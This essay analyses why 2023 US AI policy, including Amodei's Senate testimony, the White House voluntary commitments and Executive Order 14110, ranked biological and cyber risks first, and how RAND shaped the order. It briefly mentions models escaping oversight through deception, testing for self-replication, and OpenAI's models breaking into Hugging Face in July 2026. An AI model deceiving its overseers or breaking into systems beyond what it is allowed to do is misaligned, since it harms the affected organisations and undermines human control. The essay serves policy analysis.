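Amodei devoted a section of his testimony to biology but reported no research on cyberattacks. He named cybersecurity among the fields in which people could misuse AI "on a grand scale", and later wrote "we suspect" that misuse like that in biology might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains. He also listed cyber with biology among the risks that should have top priority in testing. At the hearing, Blumenthal asked him about AutoGPT, software that lets a chatbot take actions on the internet. According to Hendrix's transcript, Amodei answered that such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet", though they might be an early sign of what was to come.

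The earlier tests on GPT-4 added little urgency, because OpenAI's outside experts had found the model no better than existing tools at several hacking tasks.

Independent analysts also had more evidence to cite on weapons than on cyberattacks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published comments from its researchers in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One researcher, Caleb Withers, explained why biosecurity and cybersecurity were worrying. On weapons, he pointed to the toxic-molecule experiment and to a GPT-4-powered system that could plan and carry out chemistry experiments. He supported the cyber concern only with the general point that models trained on computer code can help automate the search for security flaws, and cited no experiment.

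Neither Amodei nor Withers mentioned stronger work on AI and hacking when explaining the danger to senators or the public, though other researchers may well have published some by that October.

Decision-makers could, however, justify testing cyber skills without an experiment. Criminals and governments were already attacking computer systems every day, while an AI-assisted biological attack was still hypothetical. Chatbots could also write code, so it was reasonable to expect that some attackers would find them useful. This supports a forecast of more attacks, or cheaper ones, but not of damage severe enough to put cyberattacks in the same class as pandemics.

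### The missing comparison with a search engine

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare a chatbot with an ordinary search engine. OpenAI's testers had done this informally and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, but the later biology studies made no such comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023), which took the danger seriously, called it "an open question" whether the chatbots of the time taught dual-use topics better than search engines did.

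Anthropic claimed that models could give a malicious person an advantage over the internet alone. This claim rested on its specialists' judgement, because a comparison with a search engine was still among the experiments Anthropic wanted to run. Casagrande acknowledged in December that the study did not establish whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine "or even a library". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found that the October hackathon did not establish this either.

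Amodei's testimony contained a partial answer. If some of the necessary knowledge was missing from Google and textbooks, a search engine would have failed at the steps that required it. But outsiders could not check this claim without seeing the questions, and it is puzzling because language models learn largely from published text. One explanation is that the facts were public but scattered. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* argued that chatbots can combine many sources and point out things that a user did not know to ask about. It gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed, possibly because its chief scientist, though a trained virologist, had misunderstood something basic about the bacterium he was working with.

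Other specialists doubted that information was the main obstacle. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), published two weeks after the order, quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union. Her research showed that each stage of the work required different, highly trained experts, and she argued that AI could not replicate the practical knowledge people gain in a laboratory. On her argument, a chatbot could help a novice much more than a search engine does and still leave them far from having a weapon.

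Those who favoured early action replied that waiting for proof would mean acting too late. Casagrande thought his team would probably have found a low risk if it had run the study a year earlier, and that dangerous models might already have been available if it had waited another year. Amodei told the senators to "skate to where the puck is going". Soice and colleagues thought the consequences of failure in pandemic biology were arguably too severe to take chances.

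This is a good reply to anyone who wanted to wait for an AI-assisted attack before acting, but a weaker reply to the critics' actual complaint, because researchers can compare a chatbot with a search engine without an attack or a dangerous model. The RAND Corporation and Gryphon ran such a comparison before the end of 2023, in which a few teams planned a biological attack on paper. In the preliminary results that Casagrande described in December, teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better than teams with only the internet, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. Researchers began publishing larger controlled trials in 2024.

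The argument that a government could act too late if it waited for proof of harm also applies to persuasion and office work, where models were improving too. Putting biology first requires the further claim that its worst case is much worse, which is a claim more about pandemics than about chatbots.

### Measured results, expert judgement and extrapolation

| Kind of evidence | Chemistry and biology | Cyberattacks |
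|---|---|---|
| Measured results | Drug-discovery software proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, but nobody tested them. Newer models answered questions about biological weapons better than older ones, but the scores are not public. | No figures in Amodei's testimony or Withers's comments |
| Expert judgement | Models already gave malicious users a small advantage over the internet alone. | GPT-4 was poor at turning security flaws into working attacks. |
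| Extrapolation | Models might fill in all the missing steps by 2025 or 2026. | Misuse similar to that in biology might be possible. |

The MIT exercise falls between the first two rows. The students got real answers from chatbots, but nobody scored them systematically, and the paper's warning depended on a subjective judgement of how useful the guidance would be.

Much of the biological evidence also came from the same few people. Esvelt co-wrote both MIT papers and prepared the White House demonstration. Casagrande apparently carried the box to that meeting, and his firm worked on both Anthropic's study and the RAND comparison. They may have been right, and few people had the expertise to do this work. But officials who heard the same warning from several sources could easily have overestimated how many independent groups were behind it.

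This evidence was enough to justify testing models for biological misuse, especially as a test costs little compared with a pandemic. It was a much weaker reason to rank weapons and cyberattacks above every other harm, because none of these studies compared them with disinformation, discrimination or loss of control.

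## What did the July 2023 White House commitments ask companies to test?

On 21 July 2023, four days before Dario Amodei testified to the Senate, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

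1. red-team their models;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect their model weights, the files that hold a trained model's abilities;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on their models;
7. prioritise research on societal risks;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

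The wording of the 2023 commitments is public, but the White House would not publicly release its 2026 framework for evaluating models, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

### The five subjects for red-teaming

Under the first commitment, companies would test new models themselves and also bring in independent experts. They promised "significant attention" to five subjects, in this order:

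- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways a model could make it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as helping to find and exploit security flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The White House did not call this a ranking, and the title of the same commitment uses a different order, with societal risks before "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". That phrase does, however, place biology and cyber under national security, and the reasons the text gives for red-teaming include guarding against national security threats but not preventing discrimination.

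The fact sheet issued the same day was narrower. It described biosecurity and cybersecurity as "some of the most significant sources of AI risks", added "broader societal effects", and left out tool use and self-replication. Reporters used this shorter version. The Associated Press story by O'Brien and Miller (2023), *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as its examples of the risks companies would test for. The fact sheet is probably a large part of why the commitments are known as a document about weapons and cyberattacks.

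The text also notes that cyber capabilities have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system", but the weapons item has no such allowance. A company could therefore find that its model was good at hacking and still argue that customers should have it.

The commitments cover radiological weapons but not nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the word "radiological" does not include nuclear weapons. OpenAI had already recruited nuclear specialists to test GPT-4, and Executive Order 14110 would include nuclear weapons three months later. The White House gave no reason for the omission, so any explanation is a guess. It may have been an oversight, although Amodei's list of testing priorities, given four days after the commitments, also named radiological materials and left out nuclear weapons. The reason may instead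 be that American law tightly restricts information about nuclear weapon design, so a private company would struggle to write a serious test or mark the answers.

### Which models the commitments covered

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, but didn't define "overall more powerful". Tim Fist pointed out in his CNAS commentary that the commitments wouldn't cover a new model only as capable as GPT-4, and it seemed to him that they wouldn't cover narrower systems either.

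This limit makes sense if the worry is what the next model will be able to do. It is poorly suited to bias, because even a fairly weak model can produce discriminatory results when an employer uses it to sort job applications. It also leaves out specialised tools, such as the drug-discovery software that had proposed toxic molecules.

Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments did not explain how red-teaming should affect a decision to release a model. They set no capability thresholds, and the companies did not promise to withhold a model if they found it posed a serious biological risk.

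### Where bias, privacy and children appear

The commitments gave more space to societal risks than their reputation suggests, though mostly outside the testing list.

| Subject | Red-teaming (commitment 1) | Public reports (commitment 6) | Research and general effort (commitment 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Named | Only as "dangerous capabilities" | Not named |
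| Cyber capabilities | Named | Only as "dangerous capabilities" | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Named | Named |
| Privacy | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Protecting children | Not named | Not named | Named |

Bias is the only subject that appears in all three commitments. Companies promised to test for it, discuss it in their public reports and prioritise research on it. They could withhold results on dangerous capabilities when publishing them would be irresponsible, but this exception does not apply to bias.

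The commitments do not oblige companies to test for privacy risks, though a company could arguably do so under "societal risks". Privacy appears in the title of the seventh commitment, but as a subject for research. Children have even weaker protection, since the only promise is the phrase "protecting children" in a list of general aims, next to "advancing privacy". A company can red-team a model for a named risk before release and publish what it finds, but it is much harder to say when a company has advanced privacy enough.

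### How the White House and the companies reached the text

The negotiation began in public on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention biology. The group discussed transparency, how to evaluate AI systems, and how to secure them against attackers. Susan Rice, who ran domestic policy, and Lael Brainard, who ran economic policy, attended alongside Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

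The administration then hosted another meeting at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices, according to the White House fact sheet of September 2023. Ee and O'Brien add that the government had briefed leading developers on cybersecurity because it was concerned that China or others might steal their models. Model theft is a different concern from models carrying out attacks, but it put the companies in regular contact with security officials.

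Ben Buchanan became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023. He had previously been director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, as his host noted in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), he said that officials called in the chief executives in May to discuss the need for commitments, "then worked with them on those commitments", and the companies returned in July. He did not say who had proposed the five subjects, but he said the companies had agreed to test for security threats and "also for a range of societal risks, bias, and discrimination".

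Others apparently had a smaller say in the commitments. The administration consulted 20 governments. Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July, but the White House described that meeting as a discussion of AI risks, not as work on the text.

### Why these five subjects

It is therefore on record that companies and officials wrote the text together. Why they settled on these subjects is a matter of inference.

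The simplest explanation is that companies readily agree to what they already do. All five subjects appear in the system card OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March, and Anthropic had already spent months having specialists test its models for biological risk. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprint from The New York Times, called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and reported experts' view that they reflected existing practice. It also described signing as a way for the companies to forestall or shape legislation. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), similarly thought the vagueness might reflect what companies would accept. In the same article, Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, said companies wanted to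 help "develop the test by which they will be graded".

But existing practice cannot fully explain the list, since it left out most of the twelve risk areas in OpenAI's card. Some of the subjects raised in May led to commitments other than testing. On jobs, companies agreed to support the training of students and workers. On deception, they agreed to label AI-generated audio and images but not text, which Ee and O'Brien thought left a gap for written disinformation. The only intellectual property the text protects is the companies' own model weights, and it does not mention copyright, although authors and artists were already suing developers.

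These omissions are consistent with commercial self-interest. No company was selling help with making nerve agents, so a promise to test for it threatened no revenue, whereas a promise about copyright or job losses could have been expensive. Job losses could also have been left out because they are hard to test for. The text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but self-interest does not easily explain why companies agreed to test for bias, since doing so could expose them to complaints about products they were already selling.

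Buchanan often said that discrimination in housing or health care was illegal before AI and remained illegal with it. If he and other officials already thought this way in 2023, they had less need for a promise on discrimination than on biological weapons, where developers had no comparable duty to test. His background in national security may also have influenced the wording. Ee and O'Brien thought the text's emphasis on safety and security gave national security more prominence than federal guidance that set it beside privacy and fairness. This suggests that security officials probably influenced the text, but it doesn't show that they chose the list.

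Existing practice is the only one of these explanations that fits self-replication well. Governments had not traditionally worried about it, and GPT-4 had been poor at it. The idea came from AI safety researchers, some of whom worked for the companies that signed. Bender objected to this item and the one on tool use, saying they did not sound "like grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected that they came from hype about machines taking over, and suggested that Nvidia and IBM might have stayed away because they were less inclined to go along with it. Both companies signed two months later, when both items were still in the text. Tool use, at least, has since proved a practical concern, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

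### The September signatories

In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The September group's version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), lists the same five subjects in the same order, still without nuclear weapons.

It differs in two ways that matter for testing. The first change widens the requirement by comparing a new model with its own developer's most advanced model. The July clause used the industry's best model, so a company well behind OpenAI could have signed without ever having to red-team a model. The second change narrows the requirement. Companies would give the five subjects attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company that makes image software, for instance, could reasonably skip the questions about pathogens.

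### Did the companies keep their promises?

No agency was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises; journalists and academics did it instead. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but there was no exact plan for doing so, according to the story, which the Ohio broadcaster WOUB carried.

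Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

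The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The seven July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because the commitments matched its business practices better, which would support the view that those companies had promised what they were already doing.

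One indicator gave a company the point only if it had published evidence of red-teaming on all five subjects in the commitment. Two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored it. A company that tested for weapons and cyber risks but not self-replication would score the same as one that tested for nothing, so the result cannot show whether companies favoured weapons and cyber over bias. The standard is also harsh for the September group, whose text let them skip irrelevant subjects.

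Wang and colleagues stress that a low score may mean only that a company did not disclose what it was doing. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where secrecy can itself be a precaution. Eleven companies scored zero there, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that figure is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the rest exceeded 66.7%.) Companies have less excuse for staying silent about red-teaming, because in the first commitment they promised to disclose their testing procedures publicly.

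Wang and colleagues also found the promises on privacy and children exceptionally hard to score. Because the text set no clear standard, they gave credit for constructive steps that met what they considered the minimum for public accountability. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

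Earlier checks had similar results. Six of the original seven companies answered questions from MIT Technology Review in 2024, and Wang and colleagues summarise its findings as good evidence of red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy" in summer 2024. None of these checks can show how much testing the commitments caused, because that depends on what the companies would have tested anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two with full coverage, had both begun testing for biological risk before they signed.

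## What did Executive Order 14110 make of weapons and cyber, and who drafted it?

The companies' July promises were not legally binding. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 made part of the same list a legal duty, although it required companies only to report their tests, not to run them. Most of the order has little to do with weapons. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens with the harms of irresponsible AI use, listing fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation first and national security last. One of its eight principles is mainly about safety and security. The others include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy.

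Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, described the order similarly in a December 2024 CSIS interview, saying it ran from health care, hiring and housing to "some national security, but not a ton". That is fair to the order as a whole, but national security dominates section 4, which deals with testing powerful models.

### The definition in section 3(k)

Section 3(k) defined the "dual-use foundation model". Most of the definition describes a technology. The model must have learned from broad data, generally without human labelling. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. The last condition is about danger. The model must perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three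 examples of such a risk:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or concealment

The list begins with "such as", so other risks could qualify. A lawyer might have argued that a model able to put millions of people out of work threatened national economic security. But officials applying the definition had only these three examples to guide them.

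The first example describes uplift for non-experts without specifying a baseline. An official comparing a chatbot to having no help at all would reach a different answer from one comparing it to a search engine.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. A model that refused every question about pathogens would still count if it had the knowledge and someone could easily remove the refusals. Because the definition depended on what a model could do, a good score on a refusal test could not take it out of the category.

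The third example gave loss of control the same status as weapons and cyberattacks in an American legal definition. However, the order set up whole programmes of work on weapons and cyber, and nothing comparable for models that deceive their overseers.

### Benchmarks and testing tools

Section 4.1 was mostly about how to test. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, 270 days to start an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and it named two areas, cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming. These could have been broader, because the order defined red-teaming to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

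The Department of Energy had the same 270 days to plan its own testing tools. At a minimum, these had to detect outputs that might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The department also had to develop safeguards against such outputs and build tests that could assess the somewhat stronger models it expected soon. It runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so its staff were well placed to fill the gap that the July commitments had left on nuclear risks.

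### The reporting duty in section 4.2

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intention to. Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of their red-teaming. NIST's guidelines would eventually determine which red-team results counted. Until NIST finished them, companies had to include any results they had on four subjects:

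- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

These four subjects are very close to the July list and appear in the same order. The order kept biological weapons, cyber, tool use and self-replication. It dropped chemical and radiological weapons, along with July's fifth subject, societal risks such as bias and discrimination. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the administration had "built on" the July commitments with the order, and the four subjects look like a direct example of that.

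The third subject, "influence real or virtual events", is vague. Its place in the list suggests that it came from the July item on connecting models to tools and physical systems, though the phrase could also be read as a reference to propaganda.

The order entitled the government to see companies' test results on weapons and cyber, but it did not require companies to run those tests. The reporting duty covered only tests that a company had already conducted, so a developer that had never tested for biological weapons had no result to send. A developer with alarming results on discrimination could keep them to itself, at least until NIST's guidelines arrived.

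### Programmes for weapons and cyber

Section 4.4, the order's clearest statement of priority, covers CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate, in consultation with AI companies, academics and outside testers, how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, and to recommend to the president how to oversee the models involved. The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study also had to cover how AI could reduce biological risks.

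The rest of section 4.4 covers DNA rather than AI models. Companies sell made-to-order genetic material, which a buyer could use to build a pathogen. The White House science office had to write a framework encouraging sellers to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund biology research would then require the researchers they support to buy only from suppliers that followed it. Critics had objected that a would-be attacker needs materials and skill as well as information. Screening partly addresses that objection, because it makes one of those materials harder to get regardless of what a chatbot can tell the attacker.

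Cyber also had its own section, 4.3, but much of it concerned defence. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security each had to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems. Regulators had to assess how AI might make power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure easier to attack. Section 4.7 required officials to write guidelines for checking whether the government's public data could help someone build a CBRN weapon or an autonomous hacking tool.

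### Why the duty on companies concerned security

A president can impose new duties on private companies only if Congress has given him the power by statute, and in October 2023 Congress had passed no general law on testing AI. For the reporting duty, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that Buchanan described to the Washington AI Network as a wartime authority. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) explained that the Act was relevant because the reports would help ensure that American industry could supply what the country's defence needed.

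Under the Defense Production Act, the government could ask about a model's usefulness for biological attacks or about the theft of its weights. It would have been much harder to argue that national defence required a company to report whether its model ranked job applicants by race. The Commerce Department used the same justification when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) presented the rule as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities". The bureau also runs export controls. Even this use of the Act raised legal questions, and *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, discusses how a president could lawfully apply it to AI.

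A second duty rested on a statute about economic emergencies. President Barack Obama had declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in 2015, and it was still in force. Biden used it to order rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The legal argument for this duty required a cyber threat, which the 2015 declaration had already established, regardless of what the models of 2023 could do.

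The order handled civil rights differently. It committed the government to enforcing existing laws on consumer protection and discrimination, and stated that using AI does not excuse anyone from them. Under this approach, an agency or a court can act against an employer after its software has discriminated, but waiting until after the harm would be too late for a pandemic.

The legal basis explains much of the reason bias was missing from the reports, but not all of it. Biden needed no wartime statute to instruct NIST, a government agency, to create the benchmarks in section 4.1. He could have told it to concentrate on discrimination, either alongside cyber and biology or instead of them, but the text named cyber and biology. The Defense Production Act also did not require the drafters to choose biological weapons over chemical ones, or self-replication over sabotage. Officials also choose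 a statute to suit what they want to do. If they had mainly wanted reports on bias, they would have looked for a different law or gone to Congress.

### The compute threshold

A company cannot easily know whether a model meets the definition in section 3(k) until it has built and tested the model. The order therefore set a simpler interim rule that companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications. The Secretary of Commerce could replace this figure after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

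A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about:

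6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the developer of this very large model would have had nothing to report under the interim rule. With the same number of parameters, the model would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to exceed the threshold.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order*, a discussion among policy analysts, put this at around 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

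For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23 operations, 1,000 times lower than for other models. The same cluster could in theory reach it in under 17 minutes. The order doesn't explain the difference, but presumably the drafters thought a specialised model could become dangerous with much less computing power, since all of it goes into learning biology. No other subject got its own limit, and in the ChinaTalk discussion Bill Drexel called biosecurity "the preeminent AI safety challenge".

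The lower limit for biological models fits badly with the definition. A model trained mostly on DNA has not learned from broad data, is not useful in a wide range of contexts, and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. It looks as if someone added this limit to a scheme designed for chatbots.

### Was compute the wrong trigger?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) object that Biden was concerned about powerful cyberattacks and novices building CBRN weapons, but his order used the amount of computation in the training run to decide who had to report. The mirage, they write, is the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it.

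Part of their argument is that dangerous systems can be small. The Ukrainian military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware in the field. A dataset of Chinese origin is meant for training software to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither application needs close to 10^26 operations. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models on chips that complied with American export controls, by using them more efficiently.

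The other part is political. Gupta and Reddie think that officials never settled what "weaponization" meant, so the threshold replaced the harm it was meant to indicate. A debate about chips and data centres could then become one about trade. They point to a January 2025 rule that used compute to extend controls on chips and model weights. Within four months the new administration announced it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy rather than a new assessment of what the models could do. Gupta and Reddie would prefer a definition of weaponization based on intent and demonstrated capability, with regularly updated tests.

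An example from chemistry supports them. The order's thresholds would not have covered the drug-discovery software that had proposed toxic molecules, one of the cases that had helped to create the concern. The software handled chemical structures, not biological sequences, so the lower threshold would not have applied to it, and it was surely far too small to reach the higher one.

Still, a measurable trigger has advantages, and Gupta and Reddie grant some of them. Officials can count chips and inspect data centres, but intent and context are hard to measure and even harder to govern. The order also asked companies about training they were still planning. A developer can work out a planned model's training compute in advance, as in the calculation above, but nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists.

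Crossing the threshold also had mild consequences. A company above 10^26 had to send the government reports that included test results on what its model could do. The order used compute to choose which companies had to report, and a crude filter may be good enough for that purpose, provided officials remember that a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe. Gupta and Reddie's objection is stronger against export controls, where crossing a threshold can prevent a country from getting chips.

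Their complaint also bears on which dangers the order recognised. They say that using AI for surveillance or targeted propaganda can amount to weaponization, and argue that people in poorer countries already face such surveillance through imported systems. Under a definition like theirs, "weapons" would cover much more than CBRN and would overlap with harms that American policy documents call societal.

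The next administration moved closer to their position on the trigger with a presidential order in June 2026, which relies on a government benchmark of what a model can do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier foundation than Biden's.

### RAND and the drafting of section 4

White House staff were responsible for the text. An interviewer at CSIS told Ben Buchanan that a panellist had said the order and the October 2024 national security memorandum read as if different presidential administrations had written them. Buchanan answered that the AI policy "was written by the same people" and that he thought the documents were consistent. He had come to AI from cybersecurity, and said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2025) that he was working extensively on cyber operations when he started exploring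 AI in 2014 and 2015.

The dispute is about outside help, especially from the RAND Corporation. Its president, Jason Matheny, had held senior technology and security posts in the Biden White House until June 2022, and had commented on drafts of OpenAI's GPT-4 card. In April 2023, three months before the July commitments, he mentioned cyber and biological weapons together in testimony to senators. According to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023), he warned of "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons, disinformation campaigns at scale".

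On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, another RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, testified to the Senate Homeland Security Committee at a hearing whose title referred to threats to national security. Alstott had also worked at the White House and the National Security Council, and before that had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence agencies. The committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists him alongside witnesses from CSIS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

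Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told the senators that existing models could already help non-state actors conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He said that without safeguards, progress would continue until a lone actor could kill millions. The published evidence at the time was much weaker than these claims, and his three-page written statement gives no experiment to support them.

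His six recommendations are worth comparing with the order, because a senator later claimed that the order had adopted all of them.

| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in section 4 |
|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them, and check the identity of customers doing very large computations | Owners report clusters; planned rules for cloud companies cover foreign customers |
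| Require security for models above 10^26 operations | Companies report the security measures they take; same figure |
| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with power to hold back unsafe models | None; companies report their own tests |
| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None |
| Require gene-synthesis suppliers to check their customers | A framework encourages customer screening |
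| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | A framework encourages screening; federal research funding depends on it |

Four of the six have a recognisable counterpart in the order, usually in a weaker form. The most demanding, a review modelled on the one aviation regulators carry out before a rocket launch, is one of the two that do not. But the match on details is striking, especially the figure of 10^26 operations, which Alstott described as several times larger than any earlier AI system. The July commitments contained nothing on operations, clusters or gene synthesis.

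### The accusation and the denials

Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the story in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election. According to the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Politico found that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson had described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

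Fox News, a conservative outlet, later quoted a RAND spokesperson saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true, because RAND staff may have written text for the White House without Matheny, their president, taking part, and the "initial recommendations" may have been draft clauses. Only the drafts could show how much of RAND's wording survived.

Cruz's letter is partisan. He calls NIST's safety standards "woke" and treats the order as a plan to censor speech. He also claims that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, but the table does not support this. His complaint is about disinformation, which he thinks the administration used as a pretext, but section 4's list of tests does not name disinformation. He never argues that the danger from biological weapons is imaginary. The letter is useful for tracing RAND's connections and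 Republicans' objections, but it has very little on whether weapons belonged at the top of the list.

### Open Philanthropy, CSET and the Horizon fellows

Much of the suspicion concerns money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation considers pandemics and advanced AI two of the main global catastrophic risks and has long funded work on both.

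Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift to RAND in October 2023, the month of the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. A separate Open Philanthropy page describes a $5.5 million gift on the same terms, which Matheny used for a technology-policy training programme and a research fund. Together these gifts make up the $16 million that Cruz said RAND had received in 2023. Open Philanthropy also lists a $14 million gift to RAND for biosecurity, which it does not tie to AI.

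CSET had an even closer relationship with the foundation. According to the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and was almost its only funder. Matheny was CSET's founding director, and Buchanan ran its programme on AI and cybersecurity. The Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on government documents the newspaper obtained in April 2026, reports that Matheny, then at the White House, hired Buchanan under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it.

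These documents concern a hiring decision, not the drafting of the order, which Biden signed well over a year after Matheny left the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself cautions that such ties do not show that a think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

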